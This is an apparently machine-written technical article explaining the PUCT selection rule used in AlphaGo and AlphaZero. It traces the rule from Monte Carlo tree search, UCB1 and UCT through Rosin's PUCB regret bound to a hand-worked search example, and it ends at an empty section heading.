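# PUCT selection with a learned policy prior in AlphaGo and AlphaZero

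## Game trees, Monte Carlo search and the problem of too many moves

PUCT, short for "predictor plus UCT", is a rule by which a game-playing program decides which move to examine next as it looks ahead. The AI company Google DeepMind used it in AlphaGo, which in October 2015 became the first program to beat a professional Go player on the full-sized board without a handicap, and later in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. The rule scores each legal move by adding a bonus to the average result the search has obtained from that move so far. A neural network gives every move a probability, and a higher probability means a larger bonus. The bonus shrinks each time the search returns to the move. UCT, the earlier rule on which PUCT is based, dates from 2006 and doesn't use a neural network. It works less well on a board with several hundred legal moves.

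### The game tree

Take a position in Go or chess, the moves available from it, the replies to those moves, and so on to the end of every possible game. Together they form a game tree. The position the program has to decide is the root, every position is a node, and each move leads from one node to the next. If the tree were small, a program could solve the game by working backwards from finished games, whose results are known: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss. One move earlier, the player to move picks whatever leaves the opponent worst off, and the same reasoning carries up to the root. In symbols, the value of a position s under perfect play is

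v*(s) = max over moves a of [ −v*(s′) ]

where s′ is the position after move a. The minus sign is there because a value always belongs to the player whose turn it is, and after a move the turn has passed to the other side.

A game tree with b moves per position and d moves per game contains about b^d sequences of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives b as about 35 and d as about 80 for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. That makes roughly 10^123 sequences in chess and 10^360 in Go, too many for any computer to enumerate.

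Chess programs avoided searching to the end of the game by stopping after some number of moves and scoring the position with a handwritten formula, based on factors such as the material each side had left. Alpha-beta pruning let them skip branches that could not change the answer. This approach failed in Go because there was no usable formula. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*, called simple measures such as material "next to worthless" in Go and noted that the effect of a move may not show until 50 or 100 moves later.

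### Monte Carlo tree search

Instead of using a formula, a program can evaluate a position by finishing the game at random many times and averaging the results, a method called Monte Carlo evaluation. It is a little surprising that random play is informative about a game as exact as Go. Gelly and Silver tentatively suggest that random games sample many possible futures, so the average reflects the uncertainty of the position, whereas a single predicted line depends on one guess. The method is weak by itself. Gobble, a 1993 Go program built on it, played at about the level of a raw beginner. If the opponent's replies are random, a move that loses to one precise reply can look excellent.

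In 2006 Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, joined the random games to a tree that grows as the search runs, so that replies near the root stop being random and start to reflect what earlier games found. His program, Crazy Stone, won a computer Go tournament on the small 9×9 board. In its standard form the method repeats four steps for as long as time allows:

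1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program picks a move by some rule, then a reply, then a reply to that, until it reaches a leaf, meaning a position at the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion. It adds a new position to the tree there.
3. Evaluation. It estimates who is winning from that point, in the original version by playing one random game to the end.
4. Backup. It carries the result back up the path and updates the record of every move it passed through.

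One round of these steps is a simulation. For each move a in position s, the program stores a visit count N(s,a), which is the number of simulations that have gone through the move, and an action value Q(s,a), which is the average of their results. After a simulation through the move with result z, the program adds one to N and then moves Q toward z by 1/N of the gap.

The sign of z has to flip at each level of the tree. Suppose Black moves at the root, White replies, and the random game ends in a Black win. Black's move receives +1, so if it had averaged 0.2 over 9 simulations, it now averages 0.28 over 10. White's reply receives −1 because White lost, so an average of 0 over 3 simulations becomes −0.25 over 4. Each side can then pick the move with the higher average. Without the flip, the search would pick White moves that suit Black. Programs that write a win as 1 and a loss as 0 get the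 same effect by replacing v with 1 − v.

A position is worth what its best move is worth, so an average over all the moves tried will usually understate its value. Coulom measured this error on 9×9 positions by comparing each estimate with a better one from twice as many simulations. After 128 simulations, the average was 3.3 points too low. Taking the value of the best-looking move instead gave an estimate 37 points too high, because the highest of many noisy estimates is generally too high by chance. After 262,144 simulations, the average was 0.6 points too low and the best-looking move's value was 0.25 points too high. Crazy Stone used a blend of the two. Gelly and Silver later reported that the plain average had proved the most robust in Go and elsewhere, and AlphaGo uses it. The average becomes accurate only if most of the search's visits go to the best move, so its accuracy depends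 heavily on the rule in step 1.

### Bandits, regret and UCB1

A rule that always picks the highest average so far will drop a good move after one unlucky game. A rule that spreads its visits evenly wastes most of them. Statisticians had long studied the same tension in a simpler setting, the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces K slot machines, each with its own unknown average payoff, and learns about a machine only by playing it. The standard measure of performance is regret, the payoff the gambler loses by not having played the best machine every time. If μ* is the best machine's average payoff, μ_j the average payoff of machine j, and T_j(n) the number of times the gambler has played j in n plays, then

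regret after n plays = n μ* − Σ_j μ_j E[T_j(n)]

where E denotes the expected value. In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of n, for any strategy that does well across the board. Some exploration is the price of not knowing.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave a simple strategy that achieves logarithmic growth at every n, for any payoffs between 0 and 1. They called it UCB1, for "upper confidence bound". Play each machine once. After that, always play the machine with the largest

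x̄_j + √( 2 ln n / n_j )

where x̄_j is the machine's average payoff so far, n_j the number of times it has been played, and n the total number of plays. The second term measures doubt. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from the truth, and its size is such that the true mean exceeds the whole expression with probability at most 1/n⁴.

Suppose that after 100 plays, machine A has averaged 0.6 over 80 plays and machine B has averaged 0.5 over 20. A's bonus is 0.34, for a total of 0.94, and B's is 0.68, for a total of 1.18, so UCB1 plays B. If B keeps averaging 0.5, its bonus shrinks as it is played, and UCB1 eventually returns to A. Auer and colleagues proved that over n total plays, a machine whose mean is Δ below the best is played at most 8 ln n / Δ² times in expectation, plus a small constant.

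### UCT: a bandit at every node

UCT stands for "UCB applied to trees". Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), treated every position in the tree as a bandit of its own, with the legal moves as machines and the results of simulations as payoffs. In the form Go programmers use, the search selects the move that maximises

Q(s,a) + c √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) )

where N(s) is the number of visits to the position and the exploration constant c sets how much the bonus weighs.

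The bandit model fits game trees imperfectly, because a slot machine's odds are fixed, while the payoff of a move drifts as play further down the tree improves during the search. Kocsis and Szepesvári showed that this drift is mild enough for the estimates at the root to converge to the values under perfect play, and for the probability of choosing a wrong move there to fall to zero. In their experiments on artificial game trees with B moves per position and depth D, the number of simulations needed to find the right move grew roughly as B^(D/2), about the same as for alpha-beta. If the same scaling held for Go, that would be some 10^180 simulations. The guarantee therefore has no practical use on a large board, where the search must perform well after a few thousand simulations.

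Regret may also not be the right thing to minimise. A gambler loses money on every bad play, but a search can examine bad moves without harm as long as it ends up choosing a good one. Coulom raised this point in 2006, and Domshlak and Feldman later argued in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best fit for this kind of decision. But Coulom's own analysis offers a partial defence of UCT, because the program chooses a move only at the root. Deeper in the tree, the search estimates what a position is worth, and it should visit the best move most because the average of the results is passed up the tree.

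### What 361 moves do to UCT

An empty 19×19 board offers 361 legal moves. UCT selects moves with UCB1, which tries every option once before repeating any, so its first 361 simulations each start with a different move. There are 361 × 360 = 129,960 ways to play the first two moves and 46.7 million ways to play the first three. In 2007, Crazy Stone ran about 3,700 simulations a second from an empty board of this size. At that rate, simulating every two-move sequence once would have taken 35 seconds, and every three-move sequence three and a half hours.

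With its original constant, UCB1 keeps wasting simulations after the first round. It gives all 361 moves a second try before it gives any of them a third, which takes 722 simulations whatever the results. This happens because a move that has won both of its two simulations scores 1 + √(ln n), while a move that has lost its only one scores √(2 ln n), which is higher once n passes 340. Working programs shrank the bonus. MoGo, the first Go program to use UCT, had a variant whose bonus is at most a little over a third as large, but a smaller bonus does not remove the compulsory first try.

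Most positions in a search tree lie far from the root, and the search visits them fewer times than they have moves. UCT gives every unvisited move an infinite score, so at these positions it never uses its formula to choose between moves. Wang and Gelly reported this problem in *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, which describes the program MoGo, and added that the values of moves at such nodes mean little. They replaced the infinite score with a fixed number, the first-play urgency, so that a move that starts well can get a second visit before all the others have been tried. In test games against GnuGo, a traditional open-source program, MoGo won 45% with the urgency at 1.0, 37.5% at 1.4 and 36% at 0.8, though some of these figures come from only 100 or 200 games. The search still needs some knowledge of Go to decide which unvisited move to try first,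 because the urgency is the same for all of them.

### Move knowledge before neural networks

The crudest way to add knowledge to the search is to exclude most of the moves. *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (Coulom, 2007) fitted a statistical model to 652 games between strong amateurs. The model rated moves by local features such as captures, stone shapes and distance from the previous move, and turned the ratings into a probability for every legal move. Its top-rated move matched the human's 34.9% of the time. Coulom's program Crazy Stone then searched only the top-rated moves at each node and added more as visits to the node increased, a method called progressive widening. The second move was added after 40 simulations and the third after 96, with each further wait 1.4 times the last, so after 10,000 simulations the search was considering 14 moves at that node.

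Against GnuGo on the full board, Crazy Stone without widening won none of 192 games, even with the patterns guiding its random games. With widening it won 37.5%. On the 9×9 board, where there are far fewer moves to leave out, widening raised the win rate from 68.2% to 90.6%. Coulom found that simply playing the move his model rated highest made for "a terribly weak Go player", so ratings too poor to choose a move on their own can still be very good for guiding a search.

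Widening can leave a strong move unexplored for a long time if the heuristic rates it low. Additive bias keeps every move available and adds a term to the selection score that is larger for moves the heuristic favours and fades as visits accumulate. Christopher Rosin's PUCB, a bandit algorithm that also takes advice from a predictor, has a regret guarantee, and AlphaGo's designers adapted their rule from it. Gelly and Silver also biased the search towards moves the heuristic favoured, by starting each new move with imaginary simulations whose average was the heuristic's estimate. In MoGo, 50 imaginary simulations worked best, raising the win rate against GnuGo on 9×9 from 60% to 69%.

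Rapid action value estimation, or RAVE, needs no outside knowledge. In Go, a point is often valuable whether a player takes it now or ten moves later. RAVE scores a move using all the simulations below a position in which the same player made that move at any time, so nearly every move has a rough value after a few simulations. The program then takes a weighted average of this value and the move's ordinary average. One schedule gives the RAVE value the weight √( k / (3N(s) + k) ), which starts at 1, falls to one half when the visit count N(s) equals k, and keeps falling. At 3,000 simulations a move, RAVE raised MoGo's win rate against GnuGo from 24% to between 50% and 60%. Its estimates go wrong in close fighting, where one nearby stone can make a move vital or pointless. Gelly and Silver acknowledged that a misleading estimate can keep the best move from being tried again for many simulations,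 but argued that over many positions the method helps more than it hurts.

### How strong the programs became

Amateur Go ranks count down through the kyu grades to 1 kyu and then up through the dan grades, and each rank is worth about one handicap stone. Professionals have a separate, higher dan scale. On the KGS server, where people and programs play online, traditional programs had reached 5 kyu. By 2011 the best Monte Carlo program, Zen, held 4 dan, which put it in the top 5% of ranked players. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (2013), Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud still judged programs far weaker than the best humans. Zen and Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan by the time AlphaGo appeared.

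For finer comparisons, researchers use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that A beats B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). A player with a 200-point lead should win about 75% of games, and one with a 500-point lead about 95%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only within one pool of opponents. Gelly and Silver's 9×9 scale fixes GnuGo at 1800, while the AlphaGo paper rates the same program at 431. The AlphaGo paper rates Crazy Stone at 1929 and Fan Hui, the professional whom AlphaGo beat, at 2908, a gap of 979 points at which Crazy Stone would be expected to win about one game in 280. Because each player has a single rating, Elo also cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

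### Value networks and policy networks

AlphaGo used neural networks in two of the four steps. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights, which training fits to examples. A value network takes a position and predicts the game's result for the player to move, as a number between −1 and +1. It can be used in the evaluation step alongside the random game or in place of it. Earlier Go programs mostly played their random games to the end because no evaluator was accurate enough to justify stopping sooner.

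A policy network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. It computes a raw score z_a for each move a, then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one with the softmax formula, e^(z_a) / Σ_b e^(z_b). The search uses the probability of move a in position s as the policy prior, P(s,a), which is available before any simulation has tried the move. Coulom's pattern model also produced move probabilities, but it used local features, whereas a deep network can use the whole board. AlphaGo's policy network needed about 3 milliseconds per position, 1,500 times as long as the simple policy that picked moves in its random games, so the program ran the network once when a position joined the tree and stored the probabilities. Silver and colleagues found that RAVE no longer appeared to help once the search used these priors, and they also left out progressive widening.

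## Rosin's bandit algorithm with a predictor

AlphaGo's designers describe their selection rule as a variant of an algorithm by Christopher Rosin. Go programmers had so far relied on trial and error to combine UCB1 with a rough advance guess about which moves are good. In *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*, Rosin (2009) sought a rule for doing this with a proven bound on its regret. He presented the paper at a symposium in 2010 and published a journal version in 2011.

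### The setting

In an episode, a gambler plays n trials, each on one of K arms (slot machines). Each arm gives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn from its own fixed distribution. Before the first trial, the gambler sees some context, which a predictor uses to assign each arm i a positive weight M_i. The weights sum to 1 and stay the same throughout the episode. In Go, the context is the position at a node, each arm is a legal move, and each trial is a simulation, as in UCT. Rosin's other example is choosing which advertisement to show on a web page, where the predictor uses the page's text to suggest candidates and visitors' responses then correct the suggestion. Earlier work on "contextual bandits" let the context change on every trial, which makes the problem harder than it needs to be for tree search.

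Rosin measured performance by worst-case regret, which grows faster than UCB1's logarithmic regret for fixed gaps between the arms. Suppose there are K arms and every wrong arm's expected reward is Δ below the best. Over an episode of n trials, UCB1 then loses at most about 8K ln n / Δ. It also cannot lose more than nΔ, since each wrong pull loses Δ. These two bounds are equal at Δ = √(8K ln n / n), where both are √(8Kn ln n), so UCB1's worst-case guarantee grows as √(Kn ln n). Without a predictor, no algorithm can get worst-case regret below the order of √(Kn). Rosin wanted to replace √K with a factor that depends on the predictor's weights, without worsening the dependence on n, however poor the predictor. The bound also had to hold for episodes with fewer trials than arms.

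### The PUCB rule

Rosin called his algorithm PUCB, for "predictor + UCB". On trial t it pulls the arm with the largest

x̄_i + √( 3 ln t / (2 s_i) ) − (2 / M_i) √( ln t / t )

where x̄_i is the arm's average payoff so far and s_i the number of times PUCB has pulled it. For an arm it has never pulled, x̄_i counts as 1 and the second term as 0. On the first trial, where ln t is 0, the penalty is simply 2/M_i, so PUCB starts with the arm of greatest weight.

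The second term is UCB1's exploration bonus with a slightly smaller constant. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an arm's average differs from its true mean by more than this term is at most 1/t³ in each direction. The third term, which Rosin added, is a penalty inversely proportional to the arm's weight. It shrinks as the episode goes on, whether or not PUCB pulls that arm.

In the earlier UCB1 example, machine A averaged 0.6 over 80 plays and machine B averaged 0.5 over 20. If A has a weight of 0.5 and B has a weight of 0.25, the penalty at that point is 0.86 for A and 1.72 for B, which brings their totals to 0.04 and −0.63. PUCB therefore plays A next, whereas UCB1 would play B. If A keeps averaging 0.6, PUCB does not play B again until about trial 500. An untried machine with a weight of 0.01 scores −41.9 and would not be played for about 3.7 million trials.

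PUCB treats an untried arm as if its average reward were 1, the highest possible. The arm's score is still finite, as with MoGo's first-play urgency, so PUCB, unlike UCB1, can go an entire episode without trying an arm of low weight. The assumption also helps the proof, because the score of an untried best arm, before the penalty is subtracted, is never below the arm's true mean reward.

### The regret bound and why it holds

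Rosin's Theorem 1 states that for any n above 1, the expected regret of PUCB is at most

17 (1/M*) √(n ln n)

where M* is the weight of the best arm. K does not appear.

The proof begins by showing that PUCB tries few arms. If an arm's weight is below M*/(1.61√n), its penalty is so large that its score stays below the best arm's throughout the episode, even with an assumed payoff of 1, so PUCB never pulls it. Since the weights sum to 1, at most 1.61√n/M* arms can reach that threshold. With M* = 0.5 and 1,000 trials, PUCB tries no more than 101 arms out of 361.

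The rest of the proof limits how often PUCB returns to each suboptimal arm after the first pull. A return can happen by chance, when the best arm's average is far below its true mean or the suboptimal arm's average is far above its own. Hoeffding's inequality limits these pulls to about 3.3 per arm on average. Otherwise, PUCB returns to a suboptimal arm only if that arm's exploration bonus is still large enough to cover both the gap in payoff and the difference in penalties.

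At most 2/M* arms can have more than half the best arm's weight. Rosin treats these as an ordinary bandit problem with few arms, and their total cost is at most 11 √(n ln n) / M*. Every other arm has a penalty at least twice the best arm's, and the difference acts like an addition to the gap. If Δ_i is the arm's gap and m_i its penalty at the end of the episode, then, luck aside, PUCB returns to it at most

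6 ln n / (Δ_i + m_i/2)²

times. Each pull costs Δ_i, and a little algebra shows that the arm's total cost cannot exceed 6 ln n / m_i, which equals 3 M_i √(n ln n). Because the weights sum to 1, all these arms together cost at most 3 √(n ln n), whether there are ten of them or ten thousand. This is the step that removes K.

Rosin used loose inequalities to keep the proof simple and says that the constant 17 isn't tight. The constant matters for short searches. Regret can never exceed n, and with M* = 0.5 the bound falls below n only after about 10,700 trials, so it guarantees nothing for a search of a few thousand simulations. The theorem is of interest because it shows how the regret scales with the weights.

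### Good predictors and bad ones

With 361 arms, UCB1's factor √K is 19. A predictor that gives the best arm a weight of 0.5 reduces the factor to 2. Ignoring constants, the predictor lowers the factor only if that weight is above 1/19, or about 5%. If the predictor gives the best arm a weight of 0.001, the factor is 1,000, more than fifty times UCB1's.

Much of the extra regret for disfavoured moves is unavoidable. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, proved that an algorithm with low worst-case regret when one arm is best must have high worst-case regret when others are best. Let B_i be the worst-case regret over n trials when arm i is best. Up to constants, each B_i must be at least the smaller of n and the sum of n/B_j over all the other arms. Suppose a predictor gives one move a weight of 0.5 and splits the other half evenly among 360 moves. Rosin's factor is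 2 if the favoured move is best and 720 if any other move is. By Lattimore's condition, an algorithm that achieves 2 for the favoured move must average at least 180 over the rest, ignoring constants and logarithms. A gambler who could see every arm's reward on each trial could achieve a factor of about 2.6 for the same disfavoured move. The bandit factor is larger because the algorithm sees only the rewards of the arms it pulls. One of Lattimore's algorithms also subtracts a penalty from UCB1's score. For a target regret of √n/M_i, this penalty is half of PUCB's at the end of the episode, so Rosin's choice of form was sensible.

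Equal weights expose a weakness in Theorem 1. They carry no information, so one would hope to get UCB1's bound back, but with M_i = 1/K the factor is 361 instead of 19. Rosin repaired this by dropping the requirement that the weights sum to 1. If Z is their total and none exceeds 1, the main term of the bound becomes

4 √(n ln n) (√Z + √(1/M*))²

Setting every weight to 1/√K turns this bound into 16 √(Kn ln n), which matches UCB1's up to a constant. This improves the guarantee over weights of 1/K but doesn't change which arms PUCB pulls, because equal penalties cancel when it compares the arms.

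PUCB can also recover UCB1's logarithmic regret when the best arm is clearly better than the rest, if each arm receives two thirds of its original weight plus 1/(3K), so that no weight is near zero. Large gaps between the best arm and the rest then eventually outweigh even a completely wrong prediction, but this can take very long. With 361 arms and gaps of 0.1, Rosin's condition takes effect only after about 800 billion trials.

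### Turning probabilities into weights

Go programs had predictors that produced probabilities, such as Coulom's pattern model, and Rosin considered how to convert these into weights. Suppose P_i is exactly the probability that arm i is the best. The expected value of the bound is then

17 √(n ln n) Σ_i P_i / M_i

The sum is smallest when the weights M_i are proportional to √P_i, and it then equals (Σ √P_i)². Setting M_i = P_i instead makes every term equal 1, so the total is K however sharp the predictions are. With the square root, an arm 100 times as probable as another gets only 10 times the weight. This smaller gap helps because underweighting an arm causes a large loss in the rare case that it turns out to be the best.

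If a predictor gives one move a probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly over 360 others, square-root weights reduce the factor from 361 to 200, which is still far above UCB1's 19. If the 360 others have a probability of 1/K² each, leaving 99.7% for the favourite, the factor is 4. In episodes longer than K² trials (about 130,000 here), Rosin could also use √P_i without rescaling the weights to sum to 1. The factor is then Σ √P_i, which is 14 in the first case and 2 in the second, and it never exceeds √K. The probabilities need not be exact. If an arm's true chance of being best is at most α times the stated one, the bound grows by at most a factor of α.

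Rosin also suggested training the predictor to minimise the average of 1/M*, the quantity in his theorem, where Coulom had used a logarithmic loss. The two losses differ most when the predictor gives the best arm very little weight. A weight of 0.001 gives a loss of 6.9 under Coulom's measure and 1,000 under Rosin's. Training first requires finding a near-best arm for each training position by sampling every arm many times. With 361 arms, 1,000 positions, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, Rosin's formula gives about 6,600 pulls per arm, or 2.4 million per position. The 2009 paper contains no experiments with a Go program, and Rosin left open whether PUCB could be adapted for one.

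### What AlphaGo changed

AlphaGo's rule selects the move with the largest

Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where N(s) is the total number of visits to the moves from position s. It shares with PUCB the idea of adding a predictor to an upper confidence bound, but little of the formula survives.

PUCB subtracts a penalty that shrinks toward zero as the number of trials grows. For an arm with a weight of 0.5, the penalty is 0.86 at trial 100, 0.12 at trial 10,000 and 0.015 at trial one million, by which point the choice depends almost entirely on the observed payoffs. AlphaGo's rule multiplies the exploration bonus by the prior throughout the search. If one move has a prior of 0.5 and another 0.01, the first has 50 times the bonus of the second at equal visit counts, however long the search has run. Both bonuses become small in a long search, so the choice still comes to depend mainly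 on the action values.

The bonus also has a different form. PUCB, like UCT, divides a logarithm by the number of pulls and takes the square root of the result. AlphaGo divides √N(s) by 1 + N(s,a). In a position with 10,000 visits, ignoring the constants and the prior, a move with 100 visits gets 0.30 from the UCT term √(ln N(s) / N(s,a)) and 0.99 from AlphaGo's. A move with 9,000 visits gets 0.032 and 0.011. AlphaGo's bonus therefore favors rarely visited moves more strongly and shrinks faster as a move's visits accumulate.

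Rosin's theorem doesn't carry over to this formula, since his proof depends on the separate penalty and on a confidence term of the size given by Hoeffding's inequality. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025) notes that nobody has presented a complete proof connecting the two rules, and that researchers generally assume AlphaGo's designers found theirs by experiment. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill, Altché et al., 2020) calls AlphaGo's formula "handcrafted" and only loosely inspired by bandits, although it also supplies a justification after the fact. It describes an alternative that keeps UCT's logarithm and puts the prior inside the square root, with a bonus of c √( P(s,a) ln N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)) ). A bonus that grows as a power of the visit count is not inherently unsound. *POLY-HOOT* (Mao, Zhang et al.,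 2020) replaces a logarithmic bonus with a polynomial one for planning problems with continuous states and actions, and analyses how the algorithm performs after a finite number of simulations, but that algorithm differs from AlphaGo's and has no such prior.

Even an unmodified PUCB would lose its guarantee inside a search tree, because the theorem assumes that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) analyses a chain of D decisions in which the player can either stop or continue at each one. Stopping at once gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, stopping one step later gives 1 − 2/D, and so on down to 0, but continuing to the end gives 1. The reward for stopping therefore falls with each step toward the best outcome. With 20 decisions, c = 4 and a prior of one half on each option, the paper's bound implies that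 AlphaGo's rule needs more than 10^77 simulations to reach the end of the chain once. A complete binary tree of that depth has only about a million endpoints, so an exhaustive search would easily find the best one. UCT does even worse as the chain lengthens. The example is artificial, and a prior that favoured continuing would help, but it rules out any good regret guarantee for AlphaGo's rule that holds in all trees and for all priors.

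### Does the difference matter in play?

Go programmers noticed the mismatch soon after the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared. In *PUCT formula*, a thread on the Computer-go mailing list, Sheppard (2018) asked which formula the program actually used, since the published one looked unlike Rosin's. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote the open-source program Leela Zero, replied that he had tried both and "saw little meaningful strength difference" after tuning, but he gave no game counts or ratings. Martin Müller, a computer Go researcher, recalled in the same thread that his colleague Chenjun Xiao had tried an additive term like Rosin's and it had not worked well. Xiao had better results multiplying the prior by a UCT-style bonus with a logarithm, though he never tested AlphaGo's formula.

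These reports are informal, and they conflict over Rosin's additive term. Müller said he had never read a systematic comparison of the many combinations people had tried, and he expected the best choice to depend on how good the predictor is. Sheppard wondered whether AlphaGo's faster decay helps short searches, since a program with only 800 simulations can run out of them if it keeps exploring its first choice of move for too long. He confirmed that the papers on AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero all give the same formula, which makes a misprint unlikely. Later work suggests that the formula can be improved. Tristan Cazenave had a program generate small mathematical expressions and tested them as exploration terms in Go, with separate searches for the root and for positions near the leaves. He found expressions that beat the standard ones.

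### Two algorithms called PUCT

The name PUCT, which does not appear in Rosin's paper, replaces the B in PUCB with a T, just as UCT does with UCB. Cazenave expands it as "Prior Upper Confidence for Trees", with "prior" in place of "predictor".

An unrelated algorithm has the same initials. Auger, Couëtoux and Teytaud (2013), in *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees with Polynomial Exploration*, use PUCT for "Polynomial Upper Confidence Trees". Their score for an action a in state z is

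V̂(z,a) + √( n(z)^e / n(z,a) )

where V̂ is the average result, n counts visits, and e is an exponent below one half that depends on the depth in the tree. The formula contains no prior. Since AlphaGo's √N(s) is also a power of the visit count, a reader could easily take one for the other. The polynomial version is for problems with infinitely many possible actions, such as deciding how much electricity each of a set of power plants should produce, and it adds new actions by progressive widening. Unlike AlphaGo's rule, it comes with a convergence theorem for trees. After n simulations, the most-visited action at the root is within the order of n^(−1/(10d)) of the best possible value, where d is the depth of the tree. Convergence at that rate is very slow: at a depth of 5, halving the error bound takes 2^50 times as many simulations.

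## The selection formula, term by term

AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, selects moves in almost the same way as the original AlphaGo. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, write the rule in two parts. At each position s on the way down the tree, the search takes the move a with the largest Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where

U(s,a) = c_puct P(s,a) √( Σ_b N(s,b) ) / ( 1 + N(s,a) )

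The sum runs over every legal move b, so it equals the total number of times the search has chosen a move from this position.

### What each factor does

Q(s,a) is the action value, which AlphaGo Zero calculates from network evaluations instead of the results of random games. When a simulation reaches a leaf, the network evaluates that position once, giving a number v between −1 and 1, and the program carries v back up the path.

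P(s,a) is the policy prior. It comes from the same network evaluation as v, and the search stores it without ever revising it.

The square root of the total visit count is the same for all moves in a position, so it scales their bonuses relative to the action values without changing the order of the bonuses. It rises slightly with each simulation through the position. While a move goes unselected, its bonus doubles each time the total quadruples.

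The divisor 1 + N(s,a), by contrast, shrinks a move's bonus as the move is visited, to half after the first visit and a third after the second. The added 1 keeps the bonus finite for a move with no visits, unlike in UCT, so the prior can decide which untried move comes next.

When all the action values Q are equal, the bonus alone determines which move the search selects. It picks the move with the largest P / (1 + N), so the visits end up roughly in proportion to the priors. With priors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the first 100 visits split 70, 25 and 5. Only differences in Q can shift the visits away from the priors.

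The exploration constant c_puct sets how large those differences have to be. Silver and colleagues do not give its value. They chose their search settings by Gaussian process optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of the settings tried so far and uses it to pick the next ones. They repeated the tuning when they moved to a larger network, so the best settings may depend on the network.

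### The first selection at a new position

When a position has just been added to the tree, none of its moves has been visited. The total visit count is zero, which makes every move's bonus zero, so if all untried moves share one assumed value, their scores are equal. Taken literally, the formula gives the prior no effect on the first selection from a position, even though the prior is the only information available then to distinguish the moves.

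Many programs avoid the tie by counting visits to the position itself instead of visits to its moves. The simulation that added the position to the tree counts as one visit, so the square root starts at 1 and the search first selects the move with the highest prior. The *Alphazero Primer* from Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero), an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, defines the total this way.

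DeepMind published pseudocode for AlphaZero in December 2018, which erenon (2018) reposted as *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*. The pseudocode also uses the position's own visit count, but it does not count the initial evaluation of the root as a visit. All moves therefore tie at the first selection of each search, and Python's max function picks the one with the highest number in the program's move list. This wastes at most one simulation out of 800. A program can also break ties in favour of the higher prior, as the example below does.

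### A search worked by hand

In this example, a position has three legal moves, and the network gives move A a prior of 0.70, B a prior of 0.25 and C a prior of 0.05. To keep the arithmetic simple, every simulation through A returns a value of 0, every simulation through B returns 0.1, and every simulation through C returns 0.4. C is the best move but has the lowest prior. The exploration constant is 1.5, and an untried move counts as having a value of 0.

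Before the second simulation, A has one visit and the total visit count is 1. A scores 0 + 1.5 × 0.70 × 1 / 2 = 0.525, B scores 1.5 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.375 and C scores 0.075, so the search returns to A. The table gives the scores before each early simulation and around when the search first tries C.

| Simulation | Visits so far (A, B, C) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
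| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A (tie) |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.525 | 0.375 | 0.075 | A |
| 3 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.495 | 0.530 | 0.106 | B |
| 4 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.606 | 0.425 | 0.130 | A |
| 5 | 3, 1, 0 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.150 | A |
| 6 | 4, 1, 0 | 0.470 | 0.519 | 0.168 | B |
| 7 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.514 | 0.406 | 0.184 | A |
| 8 | 5, 2, 0 | 0.463 | 0.431 | 0.198 | A |
| … | | | | | |
| 20 | 13, 6, 0 | 0.327 | 0.334 | 0.327 | B |
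| 21 | 13, 7, 0 | 0.335 | 0.310 | 0.335 | A (tie) |
| 22 | 14, 7, 0 | 0.321 | 0.315 | 0.344 | C |
| 23 | 14, 7, 1 | 0.328 | 0.320 | 0.576 | C |

C's score rises before its first visit because the total visit count grows while C's own count stays at zero. A's score falls with each visit and partly recovers between visits. A has 14 times C's prior and the same assumed value, so C can overtake A only once A has 14 visits, which happens after simulation 21. Counting the position's own visit in the total changes a few early scores, but C still gets its first visit at simulation 22.

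That visit shows that C's value is 0.4, and the search then selects C another 16 times in a row. By simulation 39, the total visit count has grown enough for A's bonus to raise its score above C's again, and A gets one more visit. After 100 simulations, A has 25 visits, B has 11 and C has 64. A program that plays the most-visited move would choose A after 30 simulations, but C after 43 or 100.

In practice, programs run simulations in parallel because graphics processors evaluate positions much more efficiently in batches. AlphaGo Zero sent its network eight positions at once. Two selections made with the same statistics would follow the same path, so programs temporarily alter the statistics while an evaluation is pending. AlphaGo Zero uses virtual loss, which records the pending simulation as a defeat. A move that averages 0.4 over 10 visits drops to 0.27 over 11 until the real result arrives.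 Lc0 adds the visit but leaves the average unchanged, so only the bonus shrinks. This gives a more realistic choice of positions, but more simulations reach the same leaf.

### The value of a move nobody has tried

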